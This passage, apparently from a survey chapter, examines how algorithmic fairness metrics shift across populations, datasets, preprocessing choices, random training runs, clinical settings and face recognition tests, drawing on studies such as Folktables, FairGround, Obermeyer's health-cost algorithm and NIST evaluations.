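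Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk and detains everyone with more than a 50% chance of reoffending. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants have a 60% risk and the other 50 have a 20% risk. In group B, 20 have a 60% risk and 80 have a 20% risk. Sixty people in group A would not reoffend, and the court detains 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, 72 would not reoffend, and the court detains 8 of them, or 11%. The rate in group A is three times as high even though the court applies the same rule to everyone.

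Economists call this problem inframarginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that discrimination depends on what happens at the margin, where both groups should face the same threshold, while error rates also depend on people far from that threshold. To equalize the false positive rates, the court would have to release some people from group A while detaining equally risky people from group B, or detain low-risk people from group B. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences, so a common threshold for violent risk would also produce unequal error rates.

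Predictive parity has the same weakness. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives the example of police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The threshold is the same for both groups, but the lower success rate for Black drivers suggests that police require less evidence to search them.

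Search and success rates can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues construct two cases. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first case, police discriminate against red drivers by searching them at a 30% risk of carrying contraband but searching blue drivers only at 35%. In the second, they discriminate against blue drivers by searching them at 25% but searching red drivers only at 30%.

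Their alternative estimates the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates can mislead in practice too. But the estimates rely on assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution and how it varies between police departments.

Critics of error-rate metrics prefer to check calibration, meaning whether a score corresponds to the same risk in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* finds that COMPAS is not calibrated by sex. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single cut-off could detain women while releasing men who pose a higher risk. The paper also shows that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, because an institution can use different thresholds for two groups and still report calibrated risk categories.

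One reply to the critics is that the distribution of risk depends on what an institution knows about people. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that uncertain predictions often give a group with lower average outcomes a lower true positive rate, even if the model ignores group membership. In lending, reliable borrowers from that group are then less likely to get a loan. The paper proposes collecting better data on the group so that the lender can recognize more of its reliable borrowers. A gap in error rates may therefore be evidence of who is harmed by the lender's lack of information, even if the lender applies the same threshold to everyone.

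Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such gaps matter morally because, among people who will not reoffend, those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. The critics' argument also depends on accurately recorded outcomes, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* itself calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". It considers arrests for violent crime less biased than drug arrests, so the argument is weaker for a score that predicts rearrest for any offence.

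Researchers can partly separate the effect of the risk distribution from that of unequal treatment. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends reporting weighted results alongside the usual comparison of groups. In the court example, a researcher could give the high-risk defendants in group B more weight, so that they make up half of the weighted group, as they do in group A. The false positive rate would then be 33% in both groups. A gap that remained after weighting would need another explanation, such as different thresholds. Weighting doesn't explain why more people in group A are high-risk. If the data leave some people out, the researcher must also make assumptions about who is missing.

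## Experiments that vary the dataset, the place and the preprocessing

A fairness metric can change when the population does, but the formulas don't show how much metrics change in practice, or whether the fairest method on one dataset is also the fairest on another. Researchers have studied both questions by repeating the same tests with different datasets, preprocessing, or random training samples.

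### Place and time

Ding and colleagues built Folktables from the American Community Survey, a mandatory survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. It has five prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. All five record age, race and sex. The national datasets for 2018 cover between 0.6 million and 2.3 million people, compared with about 49,000 in Adult. Researchers can load each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and any year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets per task. Because everyone answers the same questions, differences between these datasets mostly reflect the people in them.

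For their main tests, Ding and colleagues used the income task and measured the demographic parity difference between white and Black people. They trained a model of many small decision trees on each state's data, then applied three interventions. One was learning fair representations, a pre-processing method that recodes the data to hide people's group, which cut the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another, setting a separate threshold for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and close to 5 in others. A researcher with data from only one state could have reported that making a model fairer barely reduces its accuracy, or that it reduces it by several points.

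Ding and colleagues then trained models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the demographic parity difference both varied widely, and either could rise or fall. Thresholds that gave equal rates of positive predictions in the home state often failed to do so elsewhere.

The results varied much less over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year up to 2018, but its demographic parity difference hardly changed, with or without an intervention. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open, but rising wages are a likely one. They lift people above the $50,000 threshold without changing their education or job, so a model from 2014 makes more mistakes but still gives positive predictions to the same share of each group. There was no recession in this period, so the result may not hold in years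 when many people change or lose jobs.

Another comparison tested whether to apply an intervention once for the whole country or separately in each state:

| | One national model: accuracy | One national model: gap | A model for each state: accuracy | A model for each state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
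| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state gave higher accuracy and, for learning fair representations, a smaller gap. But all the gaps in the table are national totals, so a national model with a gap of 0.3 points could favour white people in one state and Black people in another.

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, repeated the transfer test on 2019 data with three racial groups: white, Black and everyone else. They trained simple regression models on each state and on the whole country, and measured gaps in error rates. The national model usually had smaller gaps than the state models when both were tested on a new state. Fairness interventions reduced the gaps for both kinds of model, but the state models still varied more. They also treated the "other" group worse than the Black group relative to white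 people, and the interventions widened this difference for false positives.

Some of the variation between states is probably due to chance. After cleaning, Ghodsi and colleagues' data included only 20 Black residents of Montana and about 50 of South Dakota. The national model's gaps after intervention were unusually large in both states. But they were also unusually large in Missouri and Indiana, which each had around 2,000 Black residents in the data, so small samples can't be the whole explanation.

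Different base rates can't fully explain the variation between states either. As the example of the lender's new region showed, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves, a change in base rates alone leaves true and false positive rates unchanged. Ghodsi and colleagues measured gaps in these rates, so if the gaps vary by more than chance, high earners of the same race must differ from state to state in the model's inputs, such as occupation or hours worked.

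Comparing populations may help predict where a model will transfer well. Ghodsi and colleagues compared the average features of each state with those of the country and found that the national model tended to have smaller gaps in states that resembled the country as a whole. The pattern doesn't always hold. North Carolina is the state most like the others and Massachusetts the least, yet the two error-rate gaps they list add up to 0.35 for North Carolina and 0.30 for Massachusetts. Puerto Rico appeared to have a small gap in false negative rates only because the model trained there predicted a low income for nearly everyone.

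More recent methods have the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income models on 80,000 Californians, tuned them on three other states, and tested them on 11 more, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. A standard fairness constraint and separate thresholds both exceeded the target gap in error rates in all 11 states. A new method designed for shifts in the data came closest to the target, though its developers ran the test themselves and on only one task.

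### Seven versions of one dataset

Results can also change when data about the same people is prepared differently. In a 2024 paper, Simson and colleagues tested this on Bank Marketing, a dataset of phone calls from a Portuguese bank to its clients. The task is to predict whether the client opened a term deposit after the call.

Nine papers in their sample used this dataset, in seven different ways. The papers differed in which of two published files they used and in whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that chose age split it into two groups in three different ways, one of which compared people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. Simson and colleagues didn't count differences in the other features, so the true number of versions may be higher.

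They trained the same 13 models, 12 from an automated machine learning package and one logistic regression, on each version and averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data. They ranked the models on the equalized odds difference and on the F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. They compared the rankings from two versions using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

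The average correlation was 0.75 for the F1 score and 0.04 for the equalized odds difference. A researcher would pick much the same model for accuracy whichever version they used, but knowing the fairest model on one version would barely help them find the fairest on another. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another. The differences between models weren't trivial, since the best and worst were on average 0.10 apart in equalized odds difference. Simson and colleagues repeated the test with algorithms designed for fairness, and those rankings were unstable too.

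The figure of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of preprocessing alone. Some of the seven versions measure fairness for different attributes, and there is no reason to expect the model that treats married and single clients most equally to do the same for young and old ones. Chance may also affect the fairness rankings more than the F1 rankings, because each error rate comes from only some of the people in one group, while the F1 score uses the whole test set. These results also come from only one dataset. Still, "the fairest model on Bank Marketing" is meaningful only if the researcher also states the file, the attribute and the grouping. Papers often leave out such details. For half of the 262 experiments that Simson and colleagues checked, the paper did not clearly state which features the model used.

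### Many datasets, seven interventions

The broadest test of whether results carry over between datasets uses FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets that Simson and colleagues published in 2025. They paired each dataset with its protected attributes, alone or in combination, which gave 136 scenarios. In each scenario they trained an ordinary logistic regression and applied seven interventions: two pre-processing methods, four in-processing methods and separate thresholds for each group. They ran these eight setups with five random seeds, producing 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

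A large share of the interventions changed the metrics by 0.01 or less from the ordinary model, which is too little to matter in practice. When an intervention improved fairness, accuracy often fell. Learning fair representations, adversarial debiasing and grid search tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably and none was always best. (Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second one, which is trained to predict people's group from the first model's predictions.) Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

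Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict each intervention's effect from the properties of the dataset. For the equalized odds difference, how well the other features predict the protected attribute mattered most overall. This makes sense because a model that can't distinguish the groups has little basis for treating them differently, so an intervention has little to correct. The difference in base rates was critical for some interventions and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing depended more on the format of the data, such as the proportion of yes-or-no columns. These are correlations across the collection of datasets, so they don't prove that changing a property would change the result.

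The 136 scenarios are also less varied than 136 separate datasets would be, because the collection includes several versions of some datasets and uses many datasets more than once. Simson and colleagues reduced each protected attribute to two groups so that all seven interventions could run on every dataset. They describe their results as illustrations of what the collection can do, not as a definitive ranking.

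Simulation can isolate a cause that real datasets mix with others. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) compared five methods on artificial data, changing only the type of bias in the data. One method ranked well when the bias was in the outcomes and worst when it was in a proxy for another feature. Researchers rarely know which kind of bias real data contains, so they can't tell which ranking applies.

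Results on image data are similar. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared interventions on seven image datasets, averaging five runs each, and found that none was best on all of them. A carefully tuned ordinary model was often as good as the specialized methods. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets.

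### One intervention in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a single intervention, separate thresholds, on data from criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and education. Each dataset had two or three models, which gave 21 cases. The intervention reduced the gap in nine of the 14 cases that started with a demographic parity difference above 0.2. It increased the gap in three of the four that started below 0.05.

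The 14 cases are not independent, because two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. Counting those data once leaves six successes out of 11 or seven out of 12, depending on which evaluation is dropped.

The five failures turned out to be problems of measurement rather than evidence against the intervention. Four came from COMPAS and Folktables, where the metric compares the highest and lowest rates across all racial groups, however small. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so the prediction for one person could determine the result for the whole dataset. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the intervention reduced the gap in all four cases, though dropping small groups can hide real disparities. The last failure involved a random forest, which fits its training data almost perfectly. Thresholds chosen on that data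 worked poorly for new people, and choosing them on separate data reversed the result.

The warning about models that are already nearly fair has much weaker support. It rests on four cases from two loan datasets, which grouped borrowers by income or type of business rather than by a protected attribute. The three increases were small (0.001, 0.011 and 0.022), and a gap that starts near zero can do little except grow.

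One of the loan datasets also shows that a bad model can have a good fairness figure. Before the intervention, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was almost exactly 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, when only 20% had defaulted. This was partly because the software's settings optimized a different measure of accuracy from the original model's. Narla acknowledges that the test therefore changed two things at once.

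### Chance in training

Even with the same dataset, preparation and method, two training runs can produce different models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured the effect by training one model on each of 101 random resamples of the same training data and comparing the models' predictions for the same people. They repeated this with ten different splits into training and test data.

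Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about a given person:

self-consistency = 1 − (2 × number of negative predictions × number of positive predictions) / (number of models × (number of models − 1))

If 90 of the 101 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 11 predict the opposite, self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 11 × 90) / (101 × 100) = 0.80. If they split 51 to 50, it is about 0.5, and the prediction depends entirely on which model the court uses. The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so the models can agree completely and still be wrong.

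With random forests on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. These levels were almost identical across racial groups. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions for men were noticeably less consistent than those for women.

To reduce the arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues let the 101 models vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was itself a group of models that had already voted, which left fewer people without a prediction. The gaps in error rates were small throughout:

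| Data and groups compared | Error rate | Average single model | Vote | Two-stage vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | False negative | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| COMPAS, white and non-white | False positive | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | False negative | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

Cooper and colleagues found gaps near zero on almost all their tasks, which also included German Credit, a Taiwanese credit dataset and newer census data from California. Adult was one of two exceptions. They conclude that most of these benchmarks are close to fair before any fairness intervention, and they attribute many of the larger published gaps to the instability described earlier for COMPAS. If they are right, researchers could credit an intervention with removing a gap that would not have appeared with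 a different random seed.

The evidence about instability is stronger than the evidence about fairness. Individual models can have large gaps in opposite directions that cancel out in the table's averages, and a court or bank usually uses one model. Voting didn't consistently help, as it widened the gap on the mortgage data. The voting results also leave out people who got no prediction, even though somebody still has to decide their cases. For random forests on COMPAS, these people would be almost half the test set. The conclusion covers only error rates, so the models could still give positive predictions to very different shares of each group.

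The error rates that Cooper and colleagues report also look surprisingly low. Their false negative rates are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, whereas on the reconstructed Adult data, the trees that Ding and colleagues trained missed 42% of white high earners and 53% of Black ones. Cooper and colleagues define the rate as usual, as a share of actual high earners, but their numbers would be easier to explain as shares of everyone in the group. If the calculation did use everyone, the models missed about half of the high-earning women, and the gap on COMPAS would be seven or eight points instead of two, which would be hard to call close to fair.

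Arbitrary predictions are a problem even if the group metrics are equal. Suppose two models are each wrong about 20 people out of 100. If they are wrong about the same 20, they agree about everyone, but if they are wrong about 20 different people each, they disagree about 40. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) extends self-consistency to sets of models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates, and calculates the lowest average agreement that such a set can have. A court could choose any of these models and report similar fairness figures, but its choice would determine which defendants the model labels high-risk.

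Fairness interventions can make this worse. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of people in Adult whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy. It was 17% for ordinary training and between 28% and 47% for seven in-processing interventions. On COMPAS, it was already 93% for ordinary training.

### The case for stable conclusions

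*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that some findings hold across datasets. Hundreds of papers had proposed improvements on separate thresholds, a post-processing method from 2016. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair to the 2016 method.

Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with an equalized odds difference of 0.05, while separate thresholds for each group are 78% accurate with a difference of zero. The new method may be two points more accurate because it leaves a small gap between groups. Closing the gap completely can reduce accuracy, because it can require random decisions for some people in the groups that the model predicts best. The new method may also have started from a more accurate model, in which case the comparison is between the two underlying models.

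Cruz and Hardt removed both advantages. They wrote software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, so every method can be compared at the same level of fairness. They also introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its thresholds to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

The researchers trained 1,000 models for each test, using 50 different settings for each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method. They unprocessed all the models, kept the most accurate one, and then adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of equalized odds difference, in steps of 0.01. The 11 tests, with 11,000 models in total, covered the five Folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with only white and Black people, and a US survey of medical spending.

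In all 11 tests, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model within the margin of error, whatever gap was permitted. Ding and colleagues had predicted this for their census data. The theory is that if a model's scores are close to the best possible from the data, adjusting the thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Standard tree models probably come near that limit on large tables of census answers. Other researchers have constructed examples where the method does worse, but this didn't happen in any of the 11 tests.

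Other fairness methods can still help. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate underlying model came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods sometimes produce better scores, partly because some use far more computing time. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model, while finding the thresholds usually took seconds. But a user who wants to equalize error rates can first make the model as accurate as they can, then choose the level of fairness.

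These results come from only six datasets, all of them American surveys, and the medical one, with 49,000 people, had wide margins of error. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of their known faults, and didn't test images or text, where models may be further from the best possible scores. Separate thresholds still require knowing each person's group when the decision is made.

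### What the comparisons hold fixed

Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments arises because the researchers held different things constant. Learning fair representations is among the better methods in the FairGround experiment and among the worst in Cruz and Hardt's. It can produce very equal results but loses a lot of accuracy, so it ranks high on a fairness metric alone but low on accuracy at the same level of fairness.

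The settings of each method matter as much. An earlier benchmark tested seven in-processing methods with one fixed set of training settings and ranked one of them best. Ganesh and colleagues reran the methods on the same seven tabular datasets with different batch sizes, learning rates and model designs. On Adult, at least two other methods matched the top-ranked method under some of these settings. The top-ranked method also did less well on COMPAS and German Credit, probably because it compares the people within each training batch and small datasets use small batches. When each method used its best settings, most performed comparably, including all seven on German Credit, so a ranking with fixed settings partly reflects which method those settings suit.

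This also helps to explain the FairGround result that rankings vary a great deal from dataset to dataset when one standard model is used without tuning. When researchers tune every method, the differences between methods shrink, and chance can easily reorder small differences. We would therefore expect unstable rankings if the methods are about equally good. Comparisons with and without tuning are both useful, because an organization without the time or skill to tune a method will get results closer to those with standard settings.

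How unfair a model appears before any intervention depends on which groups are compared. On the income task, the most accurate model in the Cruz and Hardt experiment had an equalized odds difference of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with only white and Black people. With two groups, the difference was below 0.1 on the other four census tasks, and below 0.01 on two of those, which left almost nothing for an intervention to improve. This partly supports the claim by Cooper and colleagues that many benchmarks are nearly fair to begin with. But the gap of 0.16 on income comes from data on more than a million people, so it is probably not due to an unlucky training sample.

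Separate thresholds failed in five of Narla's 14 high-gap cases but in none of Cruz and Hardt's tests. Cruz and Hardt chose thresholds on data the model had not trained on, and their census tests used only the largest racial groups. Narla's failures disappeared under much the same conditions.

The two sets of census results are also compatible, because Cruz and Hardt trained and tested on people from the same population, while Ding and colleagues moved models from one state to another. Adjusting thresholds can be the best available method in every state even if no single set of thresholds works in all of them. A bank that expands from California to Texas could keep the method, but it would need Texan data that includes race and outcomes to reset the thresholds.

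When two methods perform similarly, a ranking is the wrong way to report the results. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) proposes a Bayesian calculation of the range of plausible differences between two algorithms, in both accuracy and fairness. The researcher decides beforehand the smallest difference that matters. If most of the plausible range falls below that size, the two algorithms are practically equivalent. This conclusion is less likely than a ranking to change with the next random split.

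## Clinical and face recognition systems tested in several populations

The Folktables experiments mainly varied the people in the data. A hospital that uses a model built elsewhere may have different patients, and its staff also take photographs, choose treatments and record diagnoses in their own way. Researchers have tested several medical and face recognition systems under such conditions. Errors in these systems can delay a patient's treatment or lead to the detention of the wrong person.

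### A skin-condition model in the United States and Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions, plus an "other" category, from photographs and basic patient information. The training data came from a remote diagnosis service with 17 sites in two US states. They trained the model ten times and tested it on 1,924 other cases from the same service and 1,843 cases from Colombia. A prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

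The researchers used the method described earlier to test each variable for changes after allowing for its causes. In their causal diagram, age and sex affect which skin conditions people get, and all three affect how the photographs look.

Nothing precedes age and sex in the diagram, so the researchers compared them directly. The median age was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the United States, and the balance of men and women was similar. Comparing skin conditions directly would have been misleading, because older patients get different ones. Instead, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a patient's country from age and sex alone, and used its predictions to reweight the patients so that both datasets had the same mix of age and sex. Three of the 27 categories of skin conditions still differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the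 American data, and actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage, was more common in the Colombian data.

When comparing the photographs, the researchers also weighted by condition. Images contain too many pixels to compare one by one, so they compared a model's summary of each case, and the summaries also differed. One visible difference was the number of photographs. Older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, had a median of five photographs each in Colombia and three in the United States, although this comparison covers only 18 and 61 cases, respectively.

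All three parts of the data had therefore shifted, and none of the conditions for a fairness gap to carry over were met. In basic checks, the method raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended, when the researchers compared random parts of the same dataset. It also detected the right changes when they deliberately changed the number of younger patients with one condition.

But the method doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 12.86-point gap. If the main cause is the mix of conditions, the developers need more examples of those common in Colombia, but if the main cause is the photographs, clinics could agree on how to take them. The method also compares only averages and can miss a real shift in a small sample, so part of the data may have changed even when the method detects no difference.

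### Two kinds of intensive-care unit in one hospital

In their second case, Schrouff and colleagues found a similar problem within a single Boston hospital. They took the records of 17,641 patients from its general intensive-care units and trained a model on 80% of them to predict, from the first 24 hours of data, whether a patient would stay more than three days. They then tested it on a separate 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients from two cardiac units.

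The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, so a hospital that compared only this figure would have seen no change. But the model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7.

Cardiac patients were older and more often male, and they had different illnesses and treatments. After accounting for these differences, the researchers found no significant change in test results or in the share of long stays. They think the main cause was the reason for admission, which the model was not given. This kind of analysis can cover only what the hospital recorded.

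The researchers also tried to correct the model by adjusting its predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. In those units, the equalized odds gap fell almost to zero and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. Ding and colleagues had seen thresholds fail when they moved a model to another state, and here the correction failed between wards of the same hospital. This is one model and one intervention, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a correction can get nearly perfect test results in some units while making the model less fair in others.

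### Chest X-rays from six datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used public chest X-rays from three countries in a larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets.

| Dataset | Location | Images | Records race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (training) | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
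| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No |

The models predicted whether a patient had fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no abnormality ("no finding"). Yang and colleagues compared how often the models made the errors most likely to delay treatment in each group. These errors were missing the disease, for the three conditions, and labeling a sick patient healthy, for "no finding".

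On the Boston data, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several fairness interventions closed such gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. However, the fairer "no finding" models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, which is consistent with the impossibility results.

The researchers then checked whether the models that did best in Boston also did best elsewhere. For accuracy they generally did, as in Recht's experiment with photographs, but fairness in Boston was a useful guide to fairness elsewhere only about half the time. The researchers paired each of the four tasks with age, sex, race, and race and sex combined, which gave 16 comparisons. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was at least 0.5 in eight comparisons, weakly positive in three, and negative in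 five. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung by race and sex, where models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A gap between groups can appear when a model gets worse for all of them, but by different amounts. One "no finding" model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it labeled healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, resulting in a gap of 3.2 points.

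A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight ways of choosing one using only the training site's data. They measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was than the fairest available model's, averaged over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Picking the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the training site. The researchers measured this information by training a second model to predict those attributes from the features. Among the training methods, one that penalizes a model for encoding a patient's group had the smallest average gap on the outside datasets.

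A plausible explanation is that models use demographic clues as shortcuts. If enlarged hearts are more common among older patients in Boston, a model can make more accurate predictions there by detecting signs of age, but it may be less accurate in a hospital where that link is weaker. However, removing demographic clues is not always right, because some traits affect the risk of disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

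The evidence for the new selection rule is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the comparison with the usual rule, but no rank test on 42 results per rule could produce a value that small. It seems to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of those results. If so, more resampling would make it smaller without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also overlap, and only eight involve race, all from Stanford. The study also included models for skin and eye images, but tested them only on data from the datasets they were trained on.

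### How the choice of label made an algorithm look fair

These studies assumed that the recorded diagnosis or length of stay was the right thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial system whose label was the problem. US health systems used the system, which affected millions of patients, to choose who would enter programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses.

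Autor (2025) points out in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that outside researchers can usually document a disparity in such a system but not find its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, had the inputs, scores and target of the algorithm they studied, as well as the patients' health records. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

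The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs automatically qualified for the program, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

The researchers first compared the scores with actual costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost and, by that standard, fair.

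Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Both results are possible because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so other barriers must be responsible, such as transport, work, distrust of doctors or discrimination.

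If a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a white patient with four each cost $10,000 a year, an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker. Predicting costs more accurately would not fix this. A fairness intervention that equalizes Black and white patients' costs at each score would not fix it either, because those costs are already nearly equal.

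To estimate how many patients this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation depends on the number of recorded chronic conditions, which is also a proxy. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the real disparity could be larger. Autor also notes that the approach assumes the sickest patients benefit most from the program. Even so, the evidence is stronger than anything available for COMPAS, because researchers could compare the proxy with medical tests but have no record of undetected crimes.

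According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label combining predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a way to detect such problems with less data. It compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, and reports that 1,024 records balanced by race, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. The method can only choose among recorded outcomes, so it would not help a health system that records only costs.

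### Face recognition and where developers work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms submitted by developers. In these tests, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people.

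False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were generally most common for people born in East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

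The likely reason is that developers train their algorithms largely on faces from their own country. NIST did not train the algorithms or investigate the causes, so a developer's location is only indirect evidence about the training data. Grother and colleagues chose not to average the results across algorithms, since an organization normally uses just one.

The type of photograph also affected which group had the highest error rate. On police mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. On lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than other people. Grother and colleagues relate this difference to image quality, because police use a standard set-up designed to photograph people of all races well.

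How researchers set the match threshold can hide differences in error rates between populations. Most face recognition systems use one threshold for everyone, but many academic papers report false negatives at a fixed false positive rate. By design, this leaves out any difference in false positives, the error that varies most.

NIST has continued these tests. Its results page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, lists the best and worst group for each algorithm and gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause of the gaps. In the June 2026 slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes a 2023 algorithm that wrongly matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The slides also report that some Chinese algorithms produce few false matches on Chinese faces.

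When an algorithm searches a whole database for a face, the result also depends on who is in the database. For many algorithms, if false matches are rare,

chance of a false match in a search ≈ number of people in the database × false match rate for one pair

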